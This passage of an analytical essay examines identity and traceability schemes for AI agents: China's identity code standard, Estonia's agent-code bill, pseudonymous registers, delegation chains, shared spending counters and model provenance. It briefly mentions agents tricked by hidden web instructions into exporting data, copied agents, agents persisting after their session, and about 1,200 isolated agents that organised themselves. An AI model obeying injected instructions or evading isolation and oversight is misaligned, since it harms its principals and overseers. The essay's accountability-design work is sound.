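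Registration goes through identity registration service providers. A provider verifies the agent, then opens an account for it, allocates a code and issues credentials. Later it can update, suspend, reactivate or revoke them. Suspension is useful because it lets a provider stop an agent while investigating a complaint and restore it if the complaint was groundless. The codes are hierarchical. Each successive part of a hierarchical code narrows down the holder, as country and area codes do in a telephone number, so a counterparty can usually tell from the first digits whom to ask about the rest.

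Before two agents work together, each must authenticate the other. This protects customers as well as businesses. The Leeds man's agent would check that it was dealing with the hotel's agent before sending it his card details, and the hotel's agent would check that it was dealing with his agent.

The ministry says that each code belongs to exactly one agent but doesn't define "one agent" in its explanation. If every running instance counts as one, the hypothetical firm would need 21.9 million codes a year instead of 40, and providers could hardly verify each agent thoroughly before it started work.

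The ministry also gives no figure for codes issued so far. The standard is therefore evidence of what Chinese officials want an identity system to do, but it gives little indication of how many companies use one. In June the national standards body had not yet recruited the organisations that would test the standard. SESEC reports that the body plans to make the identity code standards mandatory once it has enough pilot results, and warns that every agent operating in China might then need a code.

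Identifying an agent does not establish what its owner has allowed it to do. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* examines China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030, which calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not yet specify how to authenticate agents or establish their authority to act for users. The new standard covers authentication, at least as guidance, but a bank would still want proof that the owner had agreed to a transfer. Proving an agent's authority will matter to many people if the plan succeeds in raising the adoption of new intelligent devices and agents from 40% in 2025 to over 90% by 2030, although the plan doesn't explain how officials calculate that combined rate.

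### Estonia's agent code

Estonian residents already prove their identity to public and private services with an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, and some people have begun sharing that access with software. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* mentions an e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, who uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts, and only occasionally has to enter a Smart-ID code. When Claude works through his login, the tax authority presumably sees the activity as his.

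In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes". *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Government of Estonia, 2026) describes how an agent could act for a person, company or other organisation within limits set by its owner. For example, an agent might be allowed only to read data, or to draw up payments below a certain sum. People would no longer have to give an assistant all their rights and data at once.

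In a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), Michal called this "an AI personal identification code". Estonians use their personal codes throughout public life, and lawyers objected to the wording. One wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". Officials had dropped the wording by September. Anni Lehari, who leads a state project on agents in public services, said in ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* that the announcement had been a communications tactic. She thought it unwise to attach a new risk to the personal code, because trust in the digital state depends on it and nobody knew where the technology would be in two years.

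The original idea was to let companies register agents and to let one person register several, but by October the plan had shrunk further and covered only private individuals, with one agent each. Liina Vahtras, the minister for economic affairs, described the result as an additional code that people register for themselves, so that they can "distinguish between themselves and the machine acting on their behalf". A central database would show which agent acts for whom.

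On that description, the code identifies a person acting through software and hardly identifies an agent. This avoids the counting problem, because a woman in Tartu has one code no matter how many sub-agents she starts or how often she changes model, and the register can never have more entries than the country has eligible people. But nobody can tell from the code which of her agents did something. If she uses one agent for her taxes and another for her phone contract, and the second goes wrong, cancelling the code would stop both.

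Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry 11 pages of criticism and recommended against approving the bill as drafted. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a strong way to authenticate itself and sign. He argued that if this method is weaker than an ID card and people give the agent all their permissions, the country's overall security falls.

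The argument is sound. Today a thief who wants to file a false tax return in someone's name has to get past the card and its PIN. If the tax authority also accepts requests from that person's agent, and the agent's key is stored in a file on a laptop, the thief will target the laptop instead. The harm depends on Ansper's condition that the owner has given the agent everything. An agent that can only read last year's return is a smaller risk even with a weak key, though the return is still private. The June plan's limits would answer part of the objection if every service enforced them.

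Vahtras replied that legal and technical groups were working in parallel, and that the state wanted the law ready so that it would not delay a technical solution. Registration would be voluntary. If the engineers found that agents could not have their own authentication and signing functions, or that these cost too much, the state would drop the idea and no harm would follow. This is a fair answer to the charge that the bill itself is dangerous, but Vahtras is also conceding that the state does not yet know how to do what Ansper considers essential.

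Other critics asked who would answer for mistakes. Ats Albre, president of the Estonian IT industry association, gave the example of a business owner asking an agent to send company data to the statistics office. He thought the draft law should make it clearer that the person remains responsible. Lehari had said in September that responsibility would stay with people even if an agent obtained something like a building permit by itself.

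Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reported that the consultation on the bill lasted 12 days and that state agencies were among the critics. The Government Office was the only institution to endorse the bill by the deadline; no ministry did. The cabinet still approved it on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). The bill's stated purpose, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), is to separate a person's actions from those of their agent and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to that person. The bill needs a vote in parliament to become law.

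Services must also be able to check what an agent may do, and that work is on a slower timetable. Lehari's project, described on the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* page, runs until April 2028 on a budget of €1 million. It separates permission to read information, permission to act, and the approval or signature a person must give. An agent allowed to fetch a woman's land records could not, on that basis alone, apply for a building permit on her land. Lehari counts about 800 direct public services that need common principles, and said in September that the state had no secure way to let AI operate within them. Estonia could therefore have a legal basis for agent codes well before most offices can use them.

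### One purchase under a pseudonym

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a design that tries to make agents traceable without showing everyone whom they work for. It came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry. An agent gets a pairwise pseudonymous identifier by registering with a third party and naming the person or company responsible for it. The identifier can be traced to that person or company only through the register.

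The report of the workshop compares the code to a licence plate. The comparison is slightly off, because a car shows the same plate everywhere, and two car parks that pool their records can follow it. "Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different code. One common way to make such codes is

$$P_{\text{shop}} = F(k,\ \text{agent},\ \text{shop})$$

where *F* is a scrambling function and *k* is a secret that only the register's operator has. Two shops with two codes for the same agent cannot match them, while the operator can work out both. The agent would also need a new key pair for each shop, or the shops could match its public keys instead.

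A second component, the agent profile, holds what a counterparty might want to know before trusting the agent. Hadfield and colleagues would make some contents standard: the models the agent uses, the evaluations it has undergone, who provides it, who its principal is, what it may do and who gave that permission. Other fields would vary by industry, and one suggested field is a general statement of the agent's goals. Sensitive data could be held in escrow by a neutral third party, who would release some or all of it only through due process of law after an agent has caused harm.

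Suppose the Leeds man's agent buys him hearing aids for £1,200. It pays with a single-use card number and has the parcel sent to a locker. The shop decides how much to check. For a £5 pack of batteries, it might not ask about identity. For the hearing aids, it confirms that the code is genuine and asks the register for only one item from the profile, the agent's spending limit of £1,500. It doesn't ask for the principal's name. Two weeks after the man collects the parcel, his bank reverses the payment, and the shop goes to court.

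| Fact | Shop | Register's operator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code at this shop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That the agent bought hearing aids | Yes | No | Yes, from the shop |
| The £1,500 limit | Yes, because it asked | Yes | Yes |
| The man's name | No | No, if a separate escrow holder keeps it | Yes, from the escrow holder |
| The agent's dealings with other shops | No | Which shops asked about it, and when | Only if its order extends to them |

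The shop can sell to a stranger without keeping his name and still have someone to sue. The operator doesn't see the purchase, although a query from a shop that sells only hearing aids strongly hints at what he bought. The court gets the man's name but can't tell from the register whether he told the agent to buy, the agent misunderstood him, or someone had hijacked it. It would need the agent's logs to find out.

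Pseudonyms lose much of their benefit in an ordinary purchase. If the parcel goes to the man's house, the shop has his name and address, and two shops can use those to match their records. Pseudonyms help most when nothing else in the transaction identifies the person, such as when paying for an article or searching a medical database.

Hadfield and colleagues say the design needs no new law or government body and could start with companies adopting existing standards. That makes it easy to begin, but like Blycha and colleagues' scheme, it works only to the extent that banks, cloud companies and large shops refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

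### The three designs compared

| | China's standard | Estonia's bill | The workshop's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the identifier | Registration service providers | The state, to people who ask for one | Third-party registers |
| Who can look up the owner | Not specified in the ministry's explanation | Whoever may search the central database, with access rules still to come | The register on request, and courts where the name is in escrow |
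| How many agents one person may have | No stated limit, with one code for each agent | One, and none for companies at first | No stated limit |
| What happens on misuse | The provider can suspend or revoke the agent's credentials | The person remains responsible, and a way to withdraw authority is still in development | A court can have the owner named, and the owner can withdraw permissions |

Suspension and naming the owner address different needs when an agent is misused. If an agent is sending fraudulent invoices, suspension protects anyone who checks from the next one, but it doesn't recover any money. Naming the owner allows a victim to sue, but that may take months, during which the agent keeps operating. A workable system needs both, and each design could add what it lacks without much difficulty.

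Access to the owner's name is harder to change later. A central database of agents' owners is cheap and quick. A hotel can use it to find out who owns an agent in a second, but so can a jealous ex-husband or a curious official. The workshop's design deliberately slows every such look-up.

Limiting each person to one code also affects privacy. Every service that the person's agent visits may receive the same code, so services can combine their records. Estonia's residents lose little privacy this way because they already use one personal code across many services, but a country without such a code would be creating one.

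### Identifiers and surveillance

The most forceful privacy objection appears in *Critique and Extension of the “IDs for AI Systems” proposal*, a reply to Chan and colleagues on LessWrong. Its author argues that the issuer of an ID must first decide whether the agent is safe. Because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, stored knowledge and task, the issuer must see all three. For a personal agent, that includes its owner's illnesses, travel plans and love life. The author expects governments to want to be the issuer, and warns that this would create a surveillance system of unprecedented reach for people outside liberal democracies. By the author's figures, they make up 93% of the world's population, with 53% living under authoritarian regimes.

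The first step of this argument assumes more inspection than a register needs. A register can link an agent to its owner without judging whether the agent is safe, just as a land register records who owns a house without inspecting it. As the minister describes it, Estonia's agent code requires no such inspection. The assumption is more plausible for the workshop's optional field for an agent's goals, where an entry such as "find a divorce lawyer" would be the kind of information that worries the author. It may also be plausible in China, depending on what registration providers examine when they verify an agent.

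The objection still applies without any inspection, though, because records of use reveal enough. Suppose a woman's agent presents its credential 50 times a day, and each business checks with the register that the credential is still valid. After a year, without reading any of her instructions to the agent, the register's operator has 18,250 entries showing which clinic, newspaper, union or bank the agent contacted and when, to the minute.

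Pairwise codes stop the clinic and the bank from linking their records about her. The operator can still match all the codes because it holds the secret *k*. If the state runs the register, pseudonyms protect her from businesses but not from the state.

Published lists of cancelled credentials do better, because businesses can check an agent without contacting the register, which then has no log of checks for anyone to seize. A determined government can still order businesses to hand over their own records, including the codes, and match them with *k*. That takes thousands of demands instead of one search, which is a real obstacle to casual snooping and to a small police force, but a weak one for a state that can require every business to report automatically or change the rules so that each check goes through the register.

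Escrow works only if the holder can refuse to release a name. Engineers can strengthen it by splitting the key that unlocks the name between two organisations, such as a court and a privacy regulator, so that neither can open the file alone. An official who wants the name behind a protester's agent then has to persuade both, which is harder if they are independent but adds little protection if the same ministry appoints the judge and the regulator. Keeping half of the key abroad would help, but the governments that people most need protection from are the least likely to allow it.

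China is the hardest case. The ministry's explanation of its standard mentions neither pseudonyms nor any need for a court order to identify an owner. The plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for agent identifiers and wider use of the state's online identity service. Biometric Update reports no link between the two, but if officials connected them after the identity code became mandatory, they could tie each agent to a verified person. That could reveal much more than the name checks China already requires for phone numbers and online accounts. A phone company has a record of whom a woman called, but her agent may deal with her doctor, her bank and her employer in one afternoon.

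Estonia has a different safeguard, which applies after officials have looked at someone's data. Since 2017 people have been able to see online which state bodies have viewed their data, but only for the 22 databases whose owners chose to join. A bill that the cabinet approved in November 2026 would make the service compulsory and extend it to about 300 more databases, according to ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*. The police and the security service would also have to take part, though a person under investigation would not learn that their data had been viewed until the proceedings ended. The digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the service had already exposed several cases of misuse. If the agent-code database joined, people could find out that an official had looked up their agent, and complain. This would not stop the official from looking,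 and it works only in a country where complaining is safe and sometimes gets results.

The LessWrong author's remedy is to require IDs only for business and government agents. A personal agent would show a user ID and perhaps its model version, and only a court order could reveal more. Estonia's bill does the reverse by offering codes to private individuals and leaving companies for later, though nobody has to take one. The author is right that a company has a weaker claim to privacy than a person, and that the state has the least reason to hide which agents are its own. But agents don't come labelled as personal or business. A fraudster would call his agent personal, and the Leeds man's agent can reserve forty hotel rooms as easily as a travel company's can.

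It makes more sense to base the requirement on what an agent does. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash, and they would apply stricter rules to agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or make biological materials. Such a rule would apply to the fraudster whatever he called his agent, and would leave no official record of an agent that booked a table or read about an illness.

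Even a narrow rule burdens people who use no agents. A bank that demands credentials from agents has to know when it is dealing with one, but an agent that logs in with its owner's password looks like the owner. The bank may then ask its human customers to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this. This burden is another reason to confine compulsory identifiers to places such as banks, where customers already have to show who they are.

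## Recording which agent started which

The credentials described so far connect one agent to its owner, but outsiders often deal with sub-agents. A sub-agent reserved the forty hotel rooms, for example. To trace its message to the man in Leeds, the hotel needs proof that he authorised his agent and that his agent authorised the sub-agent. This sequence of permissions is called a delegation chain. Security specialists use the term "traceable identity" when someone can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. With the tokens most services use, the chain usually can't be traced past the first hand-over.

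### Why an ordinary token hides the parent

A token is a string of characters that an online service accepts as permission to do certain things. Services usually issue tokens through OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. Most tokens work for whoever presents them, so if an agent gives its token to a sub-agent, the service can't tell their requests apart. If the token came from the owner's account, both agents' requests look like the owner's. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, gives the example of a web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list, which appears in the logs as a legitimate export by an employee.

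Engineers can tie a token to a key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this against theft. But it doesn't show which agent started which. If the agent shares its key with the sub-agent, the two still look the same. If the sub-agent gets its own key and token, that token doesn't have to identify the agent that started it.

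In longer chains, it is also unclear how much authority each agent should pass on. In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) imagine that Alice authorises a financial planning agent, which starts one sub-agent to analyse markets and another to reduce her taxes. They argue that OAuth mostly suits a single hand-over of authority. It leaves unclear whether the market analyst gets all of Alice's permissions or only access to market data, and whether Alice or the planner is responsible if the tax agent opens a file it shouldn't.

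### Token exchange, narrowing credentials and signed links

Since January 2020, OAuth has had an extension called token exchange that can partly record which agent started which. An agent sends its token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and receives a new one with separate fields for the person who delegated the authority and the agent now acting. If agent A starts B, and B starts C, C's token can list the person, C as the current actor, and B and A as earlier actors.

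A service can record all of those names, but the standard treats the earlier actors as information only. The service is supposed to base its decision on the person and the current actor. It could therefore accept C's token even if it had information that an attacker had hijacked B. Darinor calls this a delegation chain that nobody enforces yet.

Other credentials let a holder add restrictions without contacting a server. One such design is the macaroon, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. The issuer has a secret key *k* and uses a function, MAC, that combines a key with a message and is impractical to reverse:

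$$t_0=\text{MAC}(k,\ \text{€500 today})$$
$$t_1=\text{MAC}(t_0,\ \text{€200, before 11:00})$$
$$t_2=\text{MAC}(t_1,\ \text{€50, before 10:15})$$

A holds *t*₀, computes *t*₁ and gives it to B with the list of restrictions. B can add another restriction by computing *t*₂ for C. To remove the €200 limit, B would need *t*₀, which it can't compute from *t*₁. The issuer checks a credential by starting from *k* and repeating the calculation.

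A shop doesn't know *k*, so it has to ask the issuer. The restrictions limit what the holder may do, but they don't identify the holder unless one of them ties the credential to a particular key.

Each agent has its own key pair. When one agent starts another, the parent signs a statement that contains the child's public key, its spending limit and an expiry time. These statements form a chain that identifies the agent at every step, and a shop that trusts the first public key can check the whole chain without contacting anyone. Huang and colleagues propose giving each sub-agent its own ID with a verifiable link of this kind to its parent.

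However, B can sign a statement that lets C spend €5,000. The signature will be genuine, so the shop's software also has to compare each link with the one above it and reject any that grants wider permission. The protection therefore depends on every shop running this comparison correctly, whereas the mathematics of a macaroon prevents B from removing a restriction.

A signed link proves that B authorised C, but not that B started C. B could sign for an agent that another party started, or start an agent without signing for it. To record who started an agent, a register has to get that information from the platform running the agent.

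### What NIST and the standards bodies have finished

NIST has published principles for agent identity but not yet a tested way to build these chains. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Later documents say "SI" instead of "AI" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

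In the same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked industry how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone else's behalf, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how to make logs tamper-proof. They planned to start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This plan would have excluded the hotel's problem, because the hotel doesn't control the agents that write to it.

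Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST has since received about 650 responses and decided to look at consumer uses too. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts this kind of work.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles would give each agent its own identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access would be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it could not alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and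 technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

The final product of NCCoE's project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* will be a practice guide with example systems built in NIST's laboratories. NCCoE was still inviting comments in mid-November, according to the project's page.

The internet standards for token exchange and for requesting detailed permissions, such as one payment to one shop, are finished. Transaction Tokens are still being worked out, according to NIST's August post. They would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of agents and help ensure that the authorisation shrinks at each hand-over. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is in the early phases of work on binding an agent's credentials to a user's identity. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents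 rely on were still maturing.

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, published in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists its capabilities and how to authenticate to it. But *Who Governs the Machine?* notes that the protocol lacks a cryptographically verifiable way to assign accountability for what happens after a task is handed over.

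According to Galluzzo, most people who responded to NIST want to adapt existing standards, while a smaller group wants something new. Huang and colleagues belong to the smaller group, though they argue mainly from hypothetical examples. Adapting existing standards looks sufficient for agents inside one company, because the company's own server can issue and record every token. A chain is harder when agents A, B and C run at three companies, none of which controls the others.

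### A €500 allowance, passed down twice

Suppose a woman planning a party lets agent A spend €500 today. A starts B to handle the food, and B starts C to buy a cake. Each agent gives the one it starts a signed permission narrower than its own.

| Agent | Authorised by | Spending limit | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The woman | €500 | Today |
| B | A | €200 | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| C | B | €50 | 10:05 to 10:15 |

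At 10:08, C asks a bakery for a €45 cake and presents all three signed links. The bakery then makes these checks:

1. It finds the woman's public key in the register and confirms that she signed A's permission. It uses A's key to check B's permission, and B's key to check C's.
2. It confirms that each link fits inside the one above: €50 is no more than €200, which is no more than €500, and the times fit too.
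3. It sends C a new random number to sign, which shows that C can use the key named in the last link.
4. It confirms that €45 is below €50 and that C's ten minutes haven't run out.

The bakery now knows that an unbroken chain of permission runs from the woman to C. It doesn't know whether C has already spent €40 at another shop, whether the woman wants a cake, or whether a second copy of C has the same key. It also can't tell from the signatures whether A cancelled B's permission a minute ago.

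Suppose A discovers at 10:09 that B is following instructions hidden in a recipe website, and revokes B's link. C's chain runs through B, so a shop that checks for revoked links will now refuse C and everything else B authorised, even though B's signature on C's permission is still genuine. A and its other sub-agents can carry on. The bakery can keep the €45 because the permission was valid at the time of sale.

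A shop that checks only signatures will accept C until 10:15 and B until 11:00. Until then, B can also authorise new sub-agents.

Revocation cancels the permission but doesn't stop the program. C can keep running and can still use a shop account it opened earlier. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent with open sessions at three services. Someone can revoke the agent's token at the server that issued it, but each service may have stored the old permission and may keep accepting the agent until its session there ends.

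Token exchange has a related weakness. When B swaps its token for one that C can use, revoking B's token does not automatically invalidate the new one. Whoever builds the server has to add that feature.

### Why the budget has to be shared

Now suppose A starts three sub-agents, for food, drinks and decorations, and lets each spend €200. Every permission passes the bakery's test, because €200 is less than €500. Together the sub-agents can spend

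$$3 \times 200 = €600$$

which is €100 more than the woman allowed. A could spend its own €500 as well, for a total of €1,100. If each sub-agent authorised three more with the same €200 limit, those nine alone could spend €1,800. C can overspend even by itself, by using its €50 permission at ten shops that don't compare notes.

Narrowing permissions at each step works for permissions that don't run out. If agent A may read a calendar but not edit it, its sub-agents can't edit it either, however many of them combine their permissions. But a shop can't tell from a chain of signatures how much of a budget is left to spend.

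The simplest precaution is for A to divide the allowance in advance, for example into €200, €200 and €100. But this works only if A keeps accurate accounts, and an attacker who controls A can sign as many permissions as they like. Unspent money also can't move between agents, so the decorations agent may need another €30 while the food agent has €80 it won't use.

A shared counter is more reliable. Let *Sᵢ* be the total that agent *i* and all its descendants have spent, and *Lᵢ* its limit. Before C pays an amount *x*, the counter checks C and every agent above it:

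$$S_i + x \le L_i \quad \text{for } i = C,\ B,\ A$$

The counter approves the payment only if all three conditions hold, and then adds *x* to each total. If the food and drinks agents have each spent €200, the total under A is €400. A €200 order from the decorations agent would bring the total to €600, so the counter refuses it, but a €100 order can go through. The counter must handle one request at a time. Otherwise two sub-agents could each ask for the last €100, find it available and both spend it.

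For card payments, the bank can run this counter, since it already approves each purchase. The woman could give all her agents cards that draw on one €500 limit. Nobody already approves each use of other limited things, such as the emails an agent may send or the customer records it may open, so the platform running the agents would have to count them. Whoever runs the counter sees every use of the budget, and the agents have to stop using the budget if the counter goes offline.

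### Central entries or local logs

A register could require an entry for each of A, B and C, or it could list only A, the root agent, and require A's operator to keep a signed log of the sub-agents below it. The operator might be the woman or, more likely, the company that runs A for her.

If a million people each have an agent that starts 200 sub-agents a day, a register of roots has a million entries and changes little from day to day, while a register of every sub-agent receives 200 million new entries a day, or about 2,300 a second. Computers could file that many entries, but people couldn't check them by hand. Huang and colleagues warn that issuing, checking and especially revoking that many short-lived credentials can overwhelm existing identity systems.

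| | Every sub-agent in the register | Only the root, with signed logs below |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 200 million new entries a day in this example | A million entries, plus storage by operators |
| Delay | Each sub-agent waits for the register before it starts | None beyond signing and writing to the log |
| Privacy | The register learns when each person's agent starts a helper, and perhaps for what task | The operator has the details, and an investigator has to ask for them |
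| What survives a dishonest operator | Every entry made before the operator began hiding things | The root's entry and whatever outsiders kept |

The delay would rarely matter. If each registration took half a second, C would start one second later, because B must be registered before C. That delay is negligible for an agent with ten minutes to buy a cake, but it would make a two-second task take 50% longer. An outage is a bigger worry, because honest agents could not start sub-agents until the register was working again.

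Privacy favours local logs. As with checks on credentials, the times of the entries alone would reveal a good deal about the woman's day.

The main argument for central entries is that operators may be dishonest. A signature stops an outsider from altering a log, but the operator has the signing key. After an accident, the operator can delete B from the log, sign the new version and give it to the investigator.

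There is a cheaper way to prevent most of this. The operator can link its records by computing, for each new record *eₙ*,

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ e_n)$$

where *H* is a function that turns any input into a short code, and changing the input changes the code. Once an hour the operator sends the latest *h* to the register. If it later removes B from the log, its codes will no longer match the ones it sent. A company that runs 100,000 people's agents could combine their logs and send just 24 codes a day, which would tell the register nothing about anyone's errands.

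The operator can still falsify anything recorded since the last code, which on an hourly schedule means up to an hour of records. The operator can also leave a sub-agent out from the start or claim to have lost the log, though in the second case the codes prove that the log existed.

Records held by counterparties help here. The operator can't alter the bakery's copy of C's chain, which the woman, A and B signed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, similarly advises companies to rely on the log of the system on which an agent acted and to treat the agent's own account as only a claim. But a bakery that never asked for the chain has no copy of it. And if an operator sends a sub-agent without credentials to do something illegal, neither a central register nor a local log will record the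 sub-agent.

How much an operator's honesty matters depends on who is relying on the log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations follow agreed rules, and where agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. A firm that runs all its own agents can use a local log, because it mostly needs the log to find its own mistakes. Several firms with agreed rules could share a log. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a suitable design, ARIA, which records each delegation between agents as a separate, verifiable link in a graph. In an open environment, the bakery has no reason to trust a stranger's log, so the hourly codes and its own copy of the chain matter most.

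For most sub-agents, an entry for the root, a local log and regular codes are enough. A separate central entry makes sense when a sub-agent gains some independence, for instance by moving to another company's computers, receiving its own bank account or running for weeks after its parent has stopped. Few sub-agents do any of these things, but those that do would be the hardest for an investigator to trace through someone else's log.

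### Cases that do not fit a family tree

Everything so far assumes that each agent has one parent and its own key, and stops when its task is done, but these assumptions are often untrue.

**A fork** creates two agents with the same past. Suppose B, with €120 left, copies itself along with its private key. Both copies can then prove that they are B, and each can spend €120. Huang and colleagues would treat the copy as a distinct instance with its own ID and a recorded link to the original. The copy then needs a new key and a share of the €120. This works if the platform controls copying. If an attacker secretly copies B, the signatures look normal, but a shared spending counter will at least stop the two copies from spending more than €120 between them.

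Merging gives an agent two parents, so the record needs to list both. Suppose A combines the food agent and the decorations agent into one agent that has both their memories. Under the cautious rule described earlier, a child may do only what both parents could do. But one parent could buy only food and the other only decorations, so their child could buy nothing. It would be better to let the merged agent hold the two permissions separately, using one to buy food and the other to buy decorations, and to cancel the parents' permissions so that nobody can spend the money twice.

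Information is harder to keep separate than money. If one parent could read salaries and the other could read names, the merged agent can work out who earns what. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues raise the related question of how to decide whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from several sources. Merging also makes revocation harder. If the food agent turns out to have followed hidden instructions, those instructions may now be in the merged agent's memory. The safe course is to revoke the merged agent too, even though its other parent did nothing wrong.

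Some agents keep running after the session that authorised them ends. An employee might ask an agent to watch a supplier's prices, then leave the company while the agent keeps watching. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, an identity standards group counts orphaned identities and dormant credentials among the risks. The permission could expire, pass to someone else or require fresh approval, and expiry is the safest default. If the company wants the agent to continue, it should give the agent a new entry with a new person in charge. Chan and colleagues note that the employee, a manager who reviews the agent's work and the company might each bear some responsibility, so the entry could name the company as well as a person. The register also has to keep the entries of agents that have stopped, because running agents that descend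 from them can't otherwise be traced back to their origin.

If three sub-agents use one password or access key, a log shows three actions by the same user, so it can't be used to tell which agent acted. Revoking the key stops all three. NIST's August post describes giving agents personal and company credentials as common. Companies can give each agent its own credentials, but a shop can't make its customers do the same. The post concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

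Messages are the hardest to account for, because one agent can influence another without having started it. Suppose a supplier's agent tells B that prices will double tomorrow, and B orders forty cakes. The supplier's agent isn't B's ancestor, so it doesn't appear in B's delegation chain. In Arbel and colleagues' 2030 story, the agents working on the home network also consulted an outside service, which a record of parentage wouldn't show. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation organised themselves in this way.

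A record of messages would be much larger than a record of parents. In a family tree, 1,200 agents have at most 1,200 links to parents, but the number of pairs that could exchange messages is

$$\frac{1{,}200 \times 1{,}199}{2} = 719{,}400$$

and each pair could exchange thousands. Sending them all to a central register would be expensive and would expose people's private business. A local log is a better place for them, provided that each record includes the sender's identifier, so that an investigator who starts with B's order can find the supplier's agent and ask its operator for the other half of the conversation. Even then, the log shows that the message arrived before the order. Whether B would have bought forty cakes without it is a separate question, which the investigator might answer by running B again with the message removed.

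## Recording which model was made from which

A delegation chain can lead from the forty hotel rooms back to the man in Leeds, but it doesn't show where his agent's model came from. That matters when the fault is in the model. Suppose a developer finds that its open model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. People may have built hundreds of models from it, under other names and on other companies' computers, and the retailer's overnight hiring tool could be one of them. Nobody can warn the users of those models without knowing which models were built from the original.

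### What a parent leaves in its child

Fine-tuning changes most of the parent's weights only slightly, so the child's file closely resembles the parent's. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, also preserves this resemblance. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) measured it for a quantized copy of the model Mistral 7B, on a scale where identical weights score 1. The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

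Many people fine-tune a model by making an adapter, a small file of changes that they distribute separately. An adapter works properly only with the model whose weights it adjusts.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tuned versions of the same base, without further training. In the simplest case, each of the child's weights is an average of the parents' weights:

$$W_{\text{child}} = \alpha W_A + (1-\alpha) W_B$$

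Someone who has all three files can therefore work out α. Bin Adil and Aamir did much the same for Monarch-7B, a merge of three models whose maker had published the proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%. Their estimates were 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the method can only divide the child among the candidates the investigator includes. When they analysed a descendant of Monarch-7B and left Monarch-7B off the list, the calculation assigned 44% to a grandparent.

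Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company might collect a million answers from a large chatbot and train a small model to imitate them. None of the teacher's weights go into the student, so comparing their weights doesn't reveal the link. Any trace of the teacher is in the student's behaviour, which may include the teacher's turns of phrase or unusual mistakes. If the student started as a copy of a third model, its weights will resemble that model's, not the teacher's.

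An AI system that trains a model leaves the same traces as a human engineer would. The weights of the retailer's hiring tool would resemble the open model that the agent downloaded, but nothing in them would identify the agent. The exception is when the agent writes the training examples itself, because its model is then also the new model's teacher.

The training software could record this with little extra work, since it has to open the parent model's file and the training data anyway. It could save a hash of each (a short code that changes if the file does), along with the agent's identifier and the date. It should do so during training, because the agent may no longer be running the next day.

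### Declared parents on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence on declared parentage comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Uploaders can name a model's parent there, but they don't have to, and the site doesn't verify what they enter. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found 191,072 declared links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared descendants, and some families were nearly 40 generations deep. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of the site's downloads to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models given further general training.

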